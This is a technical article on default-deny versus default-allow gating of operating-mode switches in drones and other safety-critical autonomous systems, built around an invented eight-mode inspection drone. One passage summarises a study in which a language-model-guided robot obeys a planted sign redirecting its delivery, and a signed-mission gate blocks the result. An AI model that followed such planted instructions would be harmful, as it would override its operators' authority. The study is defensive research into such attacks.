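# Default-deny and default-allow authorisation for commands that switch operating modes in safety-critical autonomous systems

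## Operating modes, mode-switch commands and the two default rules

Default-deny and default-allow are two rules for handling a command that a machine's safety specification does not cover. Under default-deny, the machine refuses a command unless the specification permits it. Under default-allow, the machine accepts a command unless the specification forbids it. The choice matters most for mode-switch commands, which are requests from a person or software to change the machine's operating mode. An operating mode is a named configuration that sets which control laws, sensors, actuators and automatic behaviours are active. A control law is the calculation that turns a target, such as a height, into signals for the actuators, which are the motors, valves and other parts that move. Autonomous aircraft, spacecraft and industrial robots all have operating modes.

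### What one command changes

PX4 is an open-source autopilot for drones and other small vehicles. Its *Flight Modes (Developers)* defines modes as states that control how the autopilot responds to the user and moves the vehicle, so the mode determines what a movement of the control stick does. PX4's *Flight Modes (Multicopter)* describes what happens when the pilot lets go of the sticks. In Position mode, the drone levels, brakes to a stop and holds its place against the wind. In Altitude mode, it levels and keeps its height but drifts. In Stabilized mode, it levels but drifts, and may drift in height as well. In Acro mode, which is meant for loops and rolls, it stops rotating but stays tilted if it was tilted.

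A steering input changes a target within the current control law, which continues to smooth and limit the motion. A mode switch replaces that law and can also change which sensors the machine relies on. In the PX4 autopilot, for example, Position mode needs a position fix, usually from satellites, but Altitude mode does not. The widest change comes with Offboard mode, in which another computer steers. According to PX4's *Offboard Mode (Generic/All Frames)*, the pilot can then use the sticks only to change the mode. PX4 requires a valid position estimate if the other computer sends target positions, but it requires no estimate and bypasses its own control loops if that computer sends signals straight to the motors.

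Someone who switches a drone's mode can also remove or delay a protection without changing a safety setting. PX4 has failsafes, which are automatic responses to faults such as a low battery or a lost radio link. It lets custom modes postpone the failsafes it classes as non-essential, for instance so that a winch can finish its work on a low battery. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* also describes settings that list the modes in which a lost link triggers no failsafe.

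Many drones and their ground stations exchange messages in a format named MAVLink, whose *Standard Modes Protocol* defines a single short command that names the mode to enter. The vehicle answers "accepted" or "failed". Ground robots work in a similar way. In *system_modes*, a package for the robot software framework ROS 2, a mode sets the parameters of a whole group of components at once. For spacecraft, Aerospace Corporation's *AC-17(4)*, an entry on remote access, lists mode transitions with encryption key changes and software loads as privileged operations that often warrant independent approval and a check of preconditions.

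### Modes, transitions and guards

Engineers usually draw a set of modes as a state machine, a diagram with a node for each mode and an arrow for each change the machine can make. Each arrow is a transition, an ordered pair of the mode the machine leaves and the mode it enters. Going from hovering to landing is therefore a different transition from going from landing to hovering. A machine with eight modes has 8 × 7 = 56 possible transitions, and a designer may want only some of them.

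An arrow can carry a guard, a condition that must hold before the transition may happen. The guard is a true-or-false function *g*(*m*, *m′*, *x*), where *m* is the current mode, *m′* is the requested mode and *x* is the machine's state, including its height, battery charge and sensor health.

PX4 simplifies this by attaching conditions only to the destination mode. *Mode Requirements* defines these as what must hold before the drone can arm (enable its motors) in a mode or switch to that mode once armed. They include an attitude estimate, a global position, a stored mission, a working manual controller, and wind and flight time within their limits. If a condition fails on the ground, the drone will not arm with that mode selected. If it fails in flight, the pilot cannot select the mode, and if the drone is already in the mode, a failsafe starts. A rule such as "enter Offboard only from Hold"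 does not fit this scheme because it depends on the mode the drone is leaving.

### Who asks for the change

The requester is the person, ground station or program that issues a mode-switch command. An operator can flip a switch on a handheld radio control, and a ground station, typically a laptop with a map and live readings, can send a message. Onboard software can also switch modes. PX4, for example, has "mode executors", small programs that might run a take-off, then a survey, then the flight home. A user starts an executor by selecting the one mode that belongs to it, and the executor can then select any mode until the user switches modes or a failsafe triggers. A user who approves one mode may therefore have approved a whole series.

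The fourth requester is the automatic failure response. A low battery, a lost link, a lost position or a breach of the geofence (a virtual boundary around the flying area) can each make PX4 change mode. For most failsafes, it first hovers for a set number of seconds so that the user can notice and override, then flies home or lands. ArduPilot's *Battery Failsafe* describes a similar response in another open-source autopilot, which can land or fly home when the battery runs low. Flying home and landing are fallback modes, which a system enters when it cannot continue. Guards apply to these modes too. When a PX4 drone on an autonomous flight loses its position, the autopilot attempts Return, which needs a global position and a known home point. If it cannot use Return, it tries Land, which needs only a local position estimate. If that also fails, it makes a plain descent, which needs no position.

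With several requesters, the mode that someone asked for and the mode that the drone is in can differ, and MAVLink reports both.

The authorisation gate accepts or refuses each mode-switch command before it reaches the actuators. It needs the requester's identity, the current and requested modes, and the readings on which the guards depend. It also has to cover every route to the actuators, which is hard to achieve. PX4's documentation on Offboard mode warns that the autopilot cannot tell messages from an outside ROS 2 program apart from its own internal ones, in any mode. Such a program can send motion targets while the drone is in some other mode, and the two controllers then overwrite each other, with results that PX4 describes as "unexpected, and possibly catastrophic". A gate that checks only mode-switch commands would not prevent this, because no such command is sent.

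### An inspection drone with eight modes

The running example is an invented small drone with several rotors that photographs bridges and chimneys. Six of its modes follow PX4's flight modes, and the other two are maintenance functions.

| Mode | What the drone does | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| HOLD | Stops and hovers where it is | A position estimate |
| MANUAL | Follows the pilot's sticks, and levels itself when the pilot lets go | A working radio control |
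| MISSION | Flies a route that the operator uploaded | A global position and a stored route |
| RETURN | Climbs to a safe height, flies home and lands | A global position and a home point |
| LAND | Descends and lands on the spot | A local position estimate |
| OFFBOARD | Follows commands from another computer | A signal from that computer at least twice a second |
| CALIBRATE | Runs test signals through the motors so that all respond alike | Propellers off, drone on the ground |
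| UPDATE | Loads new firmware, the program that runs the flight controller | Motors off, drone on the ground |

Entering CALIBRATE in flight would destroy the drone. The mode is modelled on the procedure in PX4's *ESC Calibration*. An electronic speed controller sits between the autopilot and each motor, and calibration sends all of these controllers the same highest signal and the same lowest one. The motors should not turn, but a speed controller that already has power when the procedure begins may run its motor at maximum speed, so the instructions begin with removing the propellers. In flight, the speed controllers always have power. A multi-rotor drone stays upright only because the autopilot keeps adjusting the motors against one another. During calibration it would send them all the same signal, producing either full thrust or none, since PX4's motors normally stop at the lowest calibration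 signal. To guard against a careless start, PX4 refuses to begin if it detects a connected battery and aborts if the current jumps just after the start. The same instructions explain how to switch battery detection off for hardware that needs it off.

UPDATE is even worse because the firmware contains the control loops. While new firmware loads, nothing computes the motor signals, and the drone falls.

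### A command that the specification does not mention

Suppose that the drone's specification permits the six flying modes in flight and forbids CALIBRATE. It neither permits nor forbids UPDATE, a case known here as silence, because the engineers assumed firmware would be updated only in the workshop. The drone is hovering 40 metres above a road bridge in HOLD when the ground station sends UPDATE by mistake. A default-deny gate refuses the command and the drone keeps hovering, whereas a default-allow gate accepts it and the drone falls onto the road.

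Let *P* be the set of commands that the specification permits and *F* the set that it forbids, with no command in both. Default-deny accepts a command *c* exactly when *c* is in *P*. Default-allow accepts it exactly when *c* is not in *F*. The rules therefore differ only on commands in neither set, which are the ones the engineers did not think about. Default-deny can still be dangerous for these commands, because if the engineers had forgotten LAND instead of UPDATE, the gate would have refused a landing on a failing battery. The usual preference for default-deny is based on how much harm an unexamined mode can do.

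A specification can easily lack a rule for some modes. PX4 lets developers register new modes while the system is running, and to a ground station these look like any others. A specification that engineers approved in March has no rule for a mode that a contractor registers in June. Some gaps exist from the start. MAVLink's common message set includes test modes described as "UNDEFINED mode" and leaves their behaviour to each autopilot.

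Existing software does refuse some commands, though for other reasons. A vehicle answers "failed" to a MAVLink request for a standard mode that it does not support, but this check would pass a mode that the software supports and the safety specification omits. MAVLink can also mark a mode as one that users should not select, but the mark is only a hint to the ground station about its menus and does not block the command. PX4's mode requirements are the closest to a real authorisation check, but for modes in PX4's own source code the developer has to list them one by one. PX4 does not check a requirement that the developer forgets to list, so an omission at this level works as permission.

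### Genuine, authorised, safe

Three questions about a mode-switch command are easy to run together. Is the requester genuine? Is the command authorised? Is the resulting motion safe?

Many drones cannot verify that a command comes from a genuine sender. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026), a vulnerability notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that MAVLink does not require cryptographic authentication by default. Unless the owner turns on message signing, anyone with access to the link can send any message, including one that opens a command shell on the vehicle. The notice rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, and NIST's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026), the entry in the American vulnerability database, classes it as missing authentication for a critical function. When signing is on, the drone rejects unsigned messages.

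A valid signature leaves the other two questions open, and answering one of them does not answer the other. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a delivery robot, steered by a language model, with orders to take a package to Room 101. A sign on the way states that the destination is now Room 103. The robot can drive there without hitting anything or breaking a speed limit, so the new plan passes a physical safety check, although nobody with authority has changed the order. The paper's remedy is to have the operator sign a structured mission that lists the allowed actions, objects, places and limits. One gate compares each proposed action with that list, another checks physical safety, and the robot moves only if the action passes both.

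The first of these gates is in effect default-deny. It accepts an action only if the action belongs to the signed set, and it rejects the action or requests clarification if a field is missing or ambiguous. In 240 trials with two language models, the models followed a planted instruction 109 times, and the gate rejected all 109 resulting actions. Chepuri and Srivastava call the results preliminary and have not yet run the full system in a simulator. Rejecting all 109 is also what one should expect from a program that compares actions with a list. The models' behaviour is more informative, because it shows how often an unauthorised command can reach a gate from a planner that nobody has broken into.

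A command to the inspection drone can fail on any one of the three questions and pass on the other two. A stranger on an unsigned link sends HOLD. The specification permits the mode and hovering harms no one, but the stranger can stop the inspection whenever he likes. A trainee who is properly logged in selects OFFBOARD, which the operating company reserves for supervisors, and the other computer flies the drone well. The chief pilot, who is authorised to send LAND, sends it while the drone is over a river.

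## What an unmentioned mode should mean

Authorisation depends on what people specified earlier, whereas the requester's authenticity and the motion's safety depend on conditions when the command is given. The specification may not say whether a command is authorised, as the drone's engineers left this out for UPDATE. From here on, the permitted set *P* and the forbidden set *F* contain transitions instead of commands, and a third set, *U*, contains every transition that the specification does not mention. Default-deny accepts *P*, and default-allow accepts *P* ∪ *U*.

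### Counting the drone's transitions

The inspection drone has eight modes and therefore 56 transitions. Suppose its engineers have closed the gap over UPDATE and rewritten the specification in terms of transitions. They have certified 14, all between flying modes: from HOLD to each of the other five and back (10), from MANUAL, MISSION and OFFBOARD to RETURN (3), and from RETURN to LAND (1). They know that the 12 transitions from a flying mode to CALIBRATE or UPDATE are dangerous. Nobody needs those 12, because a technician at the workbench starts the drone directly in a maintenance mode and switches it off afterwards. For the same reason, nobody has examined the transitions from a maintenance mode straight to a flying mode.

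| Kind of transition | Total | Certified (*P*) | Known to be dangerous (*F*) | Never examined (*U*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying mode to flying mode | 30 | 14 | 0 | 16 |
| Flying mode to maintenance mode | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Maintenance mode to flying mode | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Maintenance mode to maintenance mode | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 56 | 14 | 12 | 30 |

A default-deny gate accepts 14 of the 56 transitions and a default-allow gate accepts 44. The 30 transitions on which they differ vary in risk. MISSION to LAND is probably harmless, and a pilot may want it one day, but UPDATE to MANUAL could leave a partly written program in control of the motors.

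Adding a ninth mode also affects the two gates differently. The new mode pairs with each of the existing eight in both directions, which adds 16 transitions, all initially in *U*. The default-allow gate now accepts 60 transitions instead of 44, although nobody has decided to allow the new ones. The default-deny gate still accepts 14. On an autopilot such as PX4, where developers can register modes while the system is running, this can happen between two flights.

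### Which mistakes show themselves

The usual argument for refusing the 30 comes from computer security. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting information in shared computers. One of them, "fail-safe defaults", which they credit to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, is that a system should base access on permission rather than exclusion, so that a user has no access until a rule grants it.

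Part of their argument for the principle is that a careful designer should have to justify making an object accessible. They consider it the wrong psychology to start from open access and look for reasons to close it. They add that the designers of any large system will give some objects too little thought, and that denying access to those objects is safer.

Saltzer and Schroeder point out that a mistake in a mechanism that grants explicit permission tends to cause a refusal, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in one that explicitly excludes access tends to allow it, which may go unnoticed in normal use. If the drone's engineers leave HOLD to MISSION off an allowlist, the first test flight fails to start its route and they add the entry. If they leave HOLD to UPDATE off a denylist, the omission can go unnoticed for years because nobody requests UPDATE on an ordinary flight. In arguing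 for small, simple mechanisms, Saltzer and Schroeder also note that normal use does not include attempts to use improper access paths, so they recommend techniques such as reading the software line by line.

This argument applies to omissions, not to wrong entries. If someone adds the transition from MISSION to UPDATE to the allowlist by mistake, the error gives no more warning than a gap in a denylist. But a wrong entry can do harm only after someone writes it, and a reviewer can read all 14 entries in a few minutes, which is impossible for entries missing from a denylist.

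How often people use a command also matters, because it affects how soon they notice a missing permission. Operators notice the missing HOLD to MISSION at once because every inspection needs it, but they discover a missing permission for an emergency command only in the emergency. Saltzer and Schroeder could call a refusal "a safe situation" because a file that nobody can open stays as it was. A drone that refuses a command keeps flying on a draining battery, and the security researcher Fabio Massacci has objected that in physical systems refusal may itself be unsafe. Even Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, a later review of the 1975 list, illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's alarmed emergency exit, which keeps outsiders out at all times but lets people inside leave in an emergency.

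### What a blank in a hazard list is worth

One argument for default-allow is that the engineers looked for hazards, so they would have listed the switch from UPDATE to MANUAL if it were dangerous. The strength of this argument depends on how thoroughly they looked, which we can make precise using probability.

Let *q* be the chance that a transition is dangerous before anyone examines it, and let *d* be the chance that engineers would have found and listed a danger that exists. If the transition is not on the denylist, the chance that it is dangerous is *q*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *qd*). Suppose *q* is 0.3, an invented figure. If the search was good and *d* is 0.9, the chance of danger falls to about 4 per cent. If nobody looked, *d* is 0 and the chance is still 30 per cent. The transition is missing from the denylist in both cases, because the list records the dangers engineers found and not the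 transitions they examined. Saltzer and Schroeder described the underlying difficulty in computer security. Preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, so proving that a system meets it requires showing that its designers anticipated every possible threat.

A mode's absence from an allowlist or a denylist doesn't show whether the mode is safe. But default-deny permits switches only to modes on the allowlist, and each mode is there because someone reviewed evidence for it.

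The engineers could also record every transition they examined and cleared. Those transitions would have evidence behind them and would belong in *P*, so the choice of default would affect only transitions that nobody had examined.

### Closure rules in law and logic

Legal philosophers had encountered the same problem as gaps in the law. Georg Henrik von Wright's *Norm and Action* (1963) distinguishes two senses of "permitted". An act is weakly permitted if no norm forbids it, and strongly permitted if some norm also deals with it.

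Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin used this kind of distinction in *Normative Systems* (1971) to analyse the old maxim that whatever is not forbidden is permitted. If "permitted" means weak permission, the maxim is empty, because it means only that whatever is not forbidden is not forbidden. If it means strong permission, the maxim is a substantive claim, and it is false of any legal system that has a gap. To make it true, a legislator has to add what they call a closure rule, which gives a status to every act the other rules miss.

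The drone's first specification permitted UPDATE only in the weak sense. A default-allow gate treats that as strong permission, applying a closure rule that the engineers may never have adopted. Default-deny is the opposite closure rule: whatever is not permitted is forbidden. Neither rule leaves gaps, so there is no logical reason to prefer one to the other.

Lawyers decide whether a gap in the law permits or forbids an act by asking who would suffer from the gap. Criminal law permits whatever it does not forbid, so a court cannot punish someone for an act that no law forbade at the time. Many legal systems apply the reverse rule to public officials, who may act only where the law gives them a power. The first rule protects the citizen's freedom, but a drone over a road has no such freedom to protect. It is more like the official, whose mistakes harm other people.

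### Silence in access-control languages

Software that checks permissions must either allow or block each request. XACML, a standard language for writing access rules, divides this work between a decision point, which evaluates the rules, and an enforcement point, which allows or blocks the request. The decision point can return four results: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable when no rule matches the request, and Indeterminate when it cannot complete the evaluation, for instance because information is missing.

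The enforcement point must then reduce four possible answers to two, allow or block. Version 3.0 of the standard describes a deny-biased enforcement point, which opens only on Permit, and a permit-biased one, which blocks only on Deny. It also describes a basic kind whose behaviour on NotApplicable is undefined. Suppose the drone's engineers write 14 Permit rules and 12 Deny rules in XACML. The gate will accept 14 transitions with a deny-biased enforcement point or 44 with a permit-biased one, and someone who reviews only the rules cannot tell which. The engineers can remove the doubt by combining their rules with the "deny-unless-permit" method, which returns only Permit or Deny.

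Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon, builds in the closure rule. It allows a request only if at least one permitting policy matches it and no forbidding policy does, so it refuses any request that no policy matches. In set terms, Cedar accepts *P* \ *F*, which also covers the case where the same transition is in both sets by mistake. Engineers can therefore write a broad permission and add exceptions, for example by permitting all transitions from HOLD to another flying mode and forbidding trainees to enter OFFBOARD.

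When Cedar hits an error evaluating a policy, for example because data is missing, it skips that policy. Skipping a permission makes refusal more likely, but skipping a prohibition may let the request through. Suppose a rule forbids LAND when the ground sensor reports water, and the sensor stops reporting. Cedar skips the rule, and the drone may land in water. If engineers instead make dry ground a condition of the permission, the missing reading leads to a refusal, even though a pilot with a failing battery may need to land.

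### Design domains: restrictive and permissive

Engineers of automated vehicles face the same question about driving conditions that a specification does not mention. An operational design domain is the set of conditions under which an automated driving system is designed to work, such as types of road, weather and traffic. Engineers who define one need a vocabulary, often called a taxonomy or ontology, for the conditions they may include or exclude.

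Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2020) came out of a British project that stored test scenarios for automated vehicles. It distinguishes a restrictive definition, which lists the conditions that are allowed, from a permissive one, which lists the conditions that are not.

| Is the condition on the list? | Restrictive definition | Permissive definition |
|---|---|---|
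| Yes | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
| No, but the vocabulary has a word for it | Outside the domain | Inside the domain |
| No, and the vocabulary has no word for it | Outside the domain | Undefined |

The first two rows are an ordinary allowlist and denylist. The last row covers a case outside the three sets, because *U* contains only transitions between modes that the engineers could name. If a contractor later registers a ninth mode, the transitions into it are not among the 30 unexamined ones, or even the original 56. Under the permissive form, two programmers could correctly follow the same specification and build gates that treat that mode differently. Under the restrictive form, both gates would treat it the same way. Connected Places Catapult prefers the restrictive reading for unforeseen conditions because the usual definition of a design domain covers what a system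 is "specifically designed to function" in, and nobody designs specifically for a condition they did not foresee.

The terms "restrictive" and "permissive" are easy to swap. One sentence of the same paper recommends restrictive language for wide domains, but its example, "not dirt roads", is a permissive definition according to the table. ASAM, an association that writes standards for vehicle development and testing, pairs restrictive definitions with narrow domains and permissive ones with wide domains in a concept paper for its OpenODD language. It also warns that legal language, a likely source of the confusion, treats "The court allows act x" as permissive, whereas a statement of that form belongs to a restrictive design domain.

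A list of allowed conditions and a list of prohibited ones are interchangeable as long as every condition has a name. In Connected Places Catapult's example, the vocabulary has 26 features, A to Z. One developer allows C to Y and another prohibits A, B and Z. To find suitable test scenarios, the first developer's tool identifies the features missing from the allowed list, then searches for scenarios without A, B or Z. The second developer's tool runs the same search.

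However, a scenario with a feature outside the alphabet also contains no A, B or Z, so both searches return it. In the software, the restrictive definition has become a denylist. The same could happen with the drone's gate. A programmer could subtract the 14 certified transitions from the 56 known ones and have the gate refuse the remaining 42. That gate would look like default-deny and pass every test on the eight modes, but it would accept the contractor's ninth mode. The gate has to check whether the requested transition is among the 14 and refuse it if not.

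As a further protection, Connected Places Catapult suggests putting an item named "other" at each level of the vocabulary. This item covers anything without a word of its own, so the author of a definition can deliberately include or exclude it. This may also make it easier to follow changes between versions of the vocabulary, which are a source of errors under either form.

ASAM's concept paper separates the default for the whole definition from the wording of single statements. A blank definition allows everything in the vocabulary in permissive mode and nothing in restrictive mode. The paper therefore requires an author to supply only the mode and a reference to the vocabulary. It recommends restrictive as the overall mode but lets individual statements be permissive or restrictive, so that an author can allow motorways except in rain. It also gives an example of a misleading omission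 in permissive mode. If the vocabulary includes lanes under two metres wide, a permissive definition that omits lane width implies that the vehicle can drive in a 1.5-metre lane, which few vehicles of normal size could do. ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD in April 2025, with machine-readable rules for including and excluding conditions.

### What the road-vehicle standards require

The original PAS 1883, published by Britain's national standards body, BSI, provided a list of attributes but left the format of the definition out of its scope, so it did not tell developers what an omitted attribute means. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) covers both the vocabulary and the format, and its format clauses deal with the type of definition mode and with inclusion, exclusion and conditions. BSI's *PAS 1883* (2025) is now guidance on applying ISO 34503, which contains the requirements, and adds more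 on the grammar and further examples.

The ISO standard requires the developer of a driving system to write a definition. Before deployment, the developer should compare it with the needs of the people responsible for the place of use. According to the standard, no definition will cover everything the vehicle may meet, so it also calls for an objective boundary and for fallback manoeuvres when the vehicle crosses it.

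One of its rules treats some unmentioned conditions as permitted. An author who names a broad attribute must ensure that the domain includes all the predefined attributes under it, and the draft adds that this holds even if the definition does not mention them (ISO, 2022). A developer who writes "rain" therefore includes heavy rain, and one whose system can handle only light rain, below 2.5 millimetres an hour, has to say so. For the drone, a permission for "all autonomous modes" would similarly include OFFBOARD, whether or not its author had that mode in mind. The restriction to predefined attributes would exclude modes added to the group later, which the author could not have checked.

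A shared vocabulary can also give a false impression of coverage. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* (2024) argues that "ODD taxonomy", a term standards committees use, is a misnomer because the taxonomy lists features of the world, while a design domain belongs to one particular vehicle. An ISO standard includes "snowfall", but that is not evidence that anyone has driven a given car in snow.

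Default-deny is easier to enforce for modes than for surroundings, because the gate can refuse a mode-switch command but a vehicle cannot prevent rain. A restrictive definition puts an unnamed hazard outside the domain, but the vehicle may still drive into it and may not detect that it has done so. Connected Places Catapult gives the example of an asteroid landing on a highway, which no reasonable regulator would expect every vehicle to recognise. Switching on automated driving is closer to the drone's case, since that is a mode-switch command. ISO's 2022 draft gives rejecting attempts to engage the system outside its domain as an example of what tests should cover.

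### When accepting by default makes sense

Default-allow is reasonable when mistakes do little harm. Suppose an unexamined transition is dangerous with probability *p*. Accepting it gains *b* if it turns out harmless and loses *h* if it turns out dangerous, while refusing it gains and loses nothing. Accepting is better on average when (1 − *p*)*b* > *ph*, or *p* < *b* / (*b* + *h*). If accepting a harmless transition saves the operator a £500 inspection visit and a crash onto the road costs £5 million, the gate should accept only if the chance of danger is below about 1 in 10,000. Nobody can claim that about an unexamined transition. In a simulator, a crash may lose only the value of the test, so *b* equals *h* and accepting is better on average whenever the transition is more likely harmless than not.

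The same formula explains why LAND is awkward for default-deny. If the battery is failing and the gate allows no other way down, refusing the command also leads to a crash, so *b* is about as large as *h* and the threshold is again near one half. The threshold therefore depends on the command as well as the place.

Researchers developing a new machine have a further reason to accept by default, because they need to learn what unexamined modes do. Requiring a reviewer to approve each new mode before it can run would stop the work that produces evidence about them.

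The length of the list is a more practical objection. A machine with 30 modes has 870 transitions, and engineers certifying two a day would need well over a year of working days to finish. Grouping makes the list shorter. Connected Places Catapult shows a definition of major roads that takes seven entries without groups and one, "Arterial (all)", with them. But one of the seven entries is "Other", so the short version also includes arterial roads that are not named in the vocabulary. Grouping to save time therefore brings some default-allow back into an allowlist.

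When a system refuses too much useful work, people lose that work and also look for a way around the refusals. Saltzer and Schroeder's list includes a principle that protection should be easy enough to use that people apply it routinely and correctly. The drone's crew cannot go straight from MISSION to LAND and has to send HOLD first. If that happens on every flight, the crew may ask for a switch that turns off the gate, which would also let through the 12 transitions that the engineers know are dangerous.

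The drone's engineers can test the 30 unexamined transitions under default-allow in a simulator, or with the propellers off, and keep default-deny in flight. UPDATE to MANUAL can then fail on a workbench, and the engineers can collect the evidence needed to add MISSION to LAND to the list as its fifteenth entry.

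## Listing the certified modes, transitions and tasks

To write an allowlist of mode switches, engineers first find every mode in the software. They then collect evidence for the modes they want in service, decide which mode may follow which, and name who may request each change. They remove or disable everything else. This process produced the drone's 14 certified transitions, and a mistake at any stage carries over into the gate's decisions.

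### Finding every mode

ArduPilot's *Flight Modes* lists 25 built-in flight modes, 10 of which people use regularly, for its autopilot for multi-rotor drones and helicopters. The 25 include a diagnostic mode, a mode that performs a somersault, and Turtle, which reverses motors in pairs to turn a crashed drone the right way up. A mode for helicopter emergencies works only in a simulator so far. An allowlist for this autopilot has to allow or deny each of the 25 × 24 = 600 possible transitions between modes.

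Copying the modes from the documentation is a poor way to start. ArduPilot's table has 25 rows, which matches the number of modes, but one row describes a feature that is "actually not a mode" and another describes an add-on to other modes. Two real modes, Guided_NoGPS and Avoid_ADSB, are missing from the table and appear only in a list further down.

The vehicle itself is a better source because it reports its own modes instead of those of the whole product family. In the standard modes protocol, a ground station can request a description of every available mode, and each reply includes the total number of modes so that the ground station can tell whether one is missing. The list depends on the type of vehicle, so a ground rover, for instance, does not report a take-off mode.

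Even this list can be incomplete. MAVLink has a separate command for starting a calibration, so the flight modes that the vehicle reports may not include a function like the drone's CALIBRATE. The engineers also have to search the source code and the list of accepted commands for anything that changes which program controls the motors, whatever its name. Test routines are the easiest to miss because they were never meant for use in service.

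### Phobos 1 and a routine left in memory

The Soviet Union launched Phobos 1 towards Mars in July 1988. On 2 September the spacecraft missed a scheduled contact. According to NASA's space science data archive, it was lost because of an error in software that controllers had uploaded on 29 and 30 August, which switched off the thrusters that kept the spacecraft pointing the right way. Phobos 1 lost its lock on the Sun, its solar panels turned away and its batteries ran down.

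According to a widely repeated account that goes beyond NASA's short entry, the instructions for switching off attitude control belonged to a routine for testing the spacecraft on the ground. Engineers would normally have removed the routine before launch, but it was stored in memory chips that they could not rewrite, so removing it meant replacing the computer. They were short of time and left it in. A one-character mistake in the August upload then started the routine.

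If that account is right, an on-board default-deny gate would have saved the spacecraft. Before the test routine started, the gate would have compared it with a list of routines permitted after launch and blocked it. A check on what the controllers intended to send would have found nothing wrong, because nobody on the ground had asked for the routine.

A denylist would also have worked. The engineers knew that the routine was dangerous in flight, so it belonged in the forbidden set *F*, which both default rules refuse. Phobos 1 is therefore evidence for putting some authorisation check in front of dormant code, but it is little evidence for either default. Default-deny would have been safer than default-allow only if the engineers had forgotten that the routine was there.

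### Evidence, requesters and guards

An entry on the list needs evidence gathered under stated conditions. An entry for LAND might read, "The vehicle landed within a metre of its target in all 60 trials, in wind below 8 metres a second, with the standard camera and this version of the firmware." A reviewer can accept a claim this specific, and an operator can tell when it no longer applies, whereas "LAND works" is too vague for a reviewer to accept.

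The gate should be able to check every condition before the switch. Connected Places Catapult makes this point about roads. A design domain limited to urban roads in daylight is reasonable, because a vehicle can determine in advance where those roads are and when the sun sets. A domain that includes multi-lane highways but excludes being overtaken is unreasonable, because another car may overtake at any moment. Likewise, a guard on MISSION can refer to the forecast wind along the route, but the gate could not check a condition such as "no sudden gusts" before the switch.

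Evidence that a mode is safe does not show that it is safe to enter from every other mode. Entering HOLD, the drone's gentlest mode, from MISSION only makes the drone brake and hover, but entering it from LAND can be dangerous. If the drone is 20 centimetres above the ground and the autopilot has begun to reduce thrust for touchdown, a sudden order to hover can tip it over. If the drone is landing because its battery is nearly empty, hovering uses up the charge it needs to get down. The engineers therefore test each transition under the conditions the earlier mode can leave the drone in, including its speed, tilt, height and remaining charge.

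Here are five of the 14 entries. The trials and limits are invented, as the drone is.

| From | To | Requester | Guard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOLD | MISSION | Operator at the ground station | Global position valid; stored route inside the permitted area; enough charge for the route and the flight home | 200 simulated routes, 30 flights |
| HOLD | OFFBOARD | Supervisor | Position valid; steady signal from the other computer for 5 seconds; height above 10 metres | 100 simulated signal losses, 20 flights |
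| MISSION | RETURN | Operator, pilot or battery failsafe | Global position valid; home point stored | 300 simulated returns from different points on a route, 25 flights |
| RETURN | LAND | Pilot or battery failsafe | Local position estimate valid | 150 simulated descents, 25 flights |
| LAND | HOLD | Pilot | Position valid; height above 3 metres; charge above the reserve | 80 simulated aborted landings, 15 flights |

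The requester column needs as much care as the others. If the engineers had named only the operator and the pilot in the third row, the gate would refuse the battery failsafe, and the drone would carry on along its route with a low battery. The last row, by contrast, allows only the pilot to interrupt a landing, because the pilot can see the ground, unlike software that might try to resume a survey.

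The guards in the third and fourth rows have few conditions because the drone needs these transitions when something else has gone wrong, and each extra condition could cause the gate to refuse them. The guard on OFFBOARD can be stricter because the drone can always stay in HOLD instead.

HOLD connects in both directions with every other flying mode, so the drone can make all 16 unexamined transitions between flying modes in two steps, with a hover in between. This saves the engineers a great deal of testing, because they can examine the entry into each mode from a hover and leave out the other starting points. Leaving a pair of modes off the list therefore does not stop the drone from reaching the second mode through HOLD.

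### Tests that try to break the rules

Under DO-178C, the software standard for certified aircraft that the American organisation RTCA published in 2011, developers test the transitions that can occur in normal operation. They also write robustness tests, which check how the software handles abnormal inputs. For software with modes, these include tests that try to provoke transitions the requirements do not allow. A small inspection drone would not normally have to meet DO-178C, but its engineers can use the same method.

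For the drone, that gives 14 tests in which the gate should accept and 42 in which it should refuse. If each guard has three conditions, another 42 tests request a certified transition with exactly one condition false. One more test requests a mode number that belongs to no mode, which would catch the faulty gate described earlier that refuses the 42 known bad pairs and accepts everything else. A computer can run all 99 tests overnight after every change to the software.

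These tests are based on the table, so they cannot find a mode that the engineers left out of the inventory. To catch such omissions, DO-178C requires developers at its more critical software levels to measure which parts of the code their requirements-based tests exercise and to account for any part the tests never reach. This check would reveal a forgotten test routine, because no test would have run its code.

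The standard then distinguishes two kinds of unused code. Dead code results from a development error and traces to no requirement, so developers should remove it. Deactivated code traces to a requirement but is not meant to run in the current configuration. Some deactivated code, such as an old function in a reused library, is not meant to run in any current product. Developers must show by analysis and testing that they have prevented, isolated or eliminated the ways this code could run by accident. The rest is meant to run only in certain approved configurations, and developers test it in those.

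UPDATE and CALIBRATE are like the second sort of deactivated code, because a technician needs them on the workbench. The engineers have to test that both work there and that nothing starts them in flight. The Phobos 1 routine was closer to the first sort once the spacecraft had left the ground. Under DO-178C, leaving it in memory would have been acceptable only with evidence that an upload error could not start it.

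### Checking every sequence

Testing each transition separately does not show what a sequence of permitted transitions can do. Suppose the engineers left MISSION to OFFBOARD off the list because a route may cross a live road, where they do not want another computer to take over. The operator can still send HOLD above the road, and a supervisor can then request OFFBOARD. The gate accepts both transitions because both are on the list.

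Model checking finds sequences of this kind. An engineer writes a model of the mode logic and a property that should always be true, such as "the drone never enters OFFBOARD while it is above the road". A program called a model checker then checks every state the model can reach and, if the property fails, prints a sequence of steps that breaks it. For the drone, eight modes and ten true-or-false readings make at most 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 states, which a computer can check in a moment. The checker would print the two steps through HOLD, and the engineers would then move the condition about the road into the guard on HOLD to OFFBOARD.

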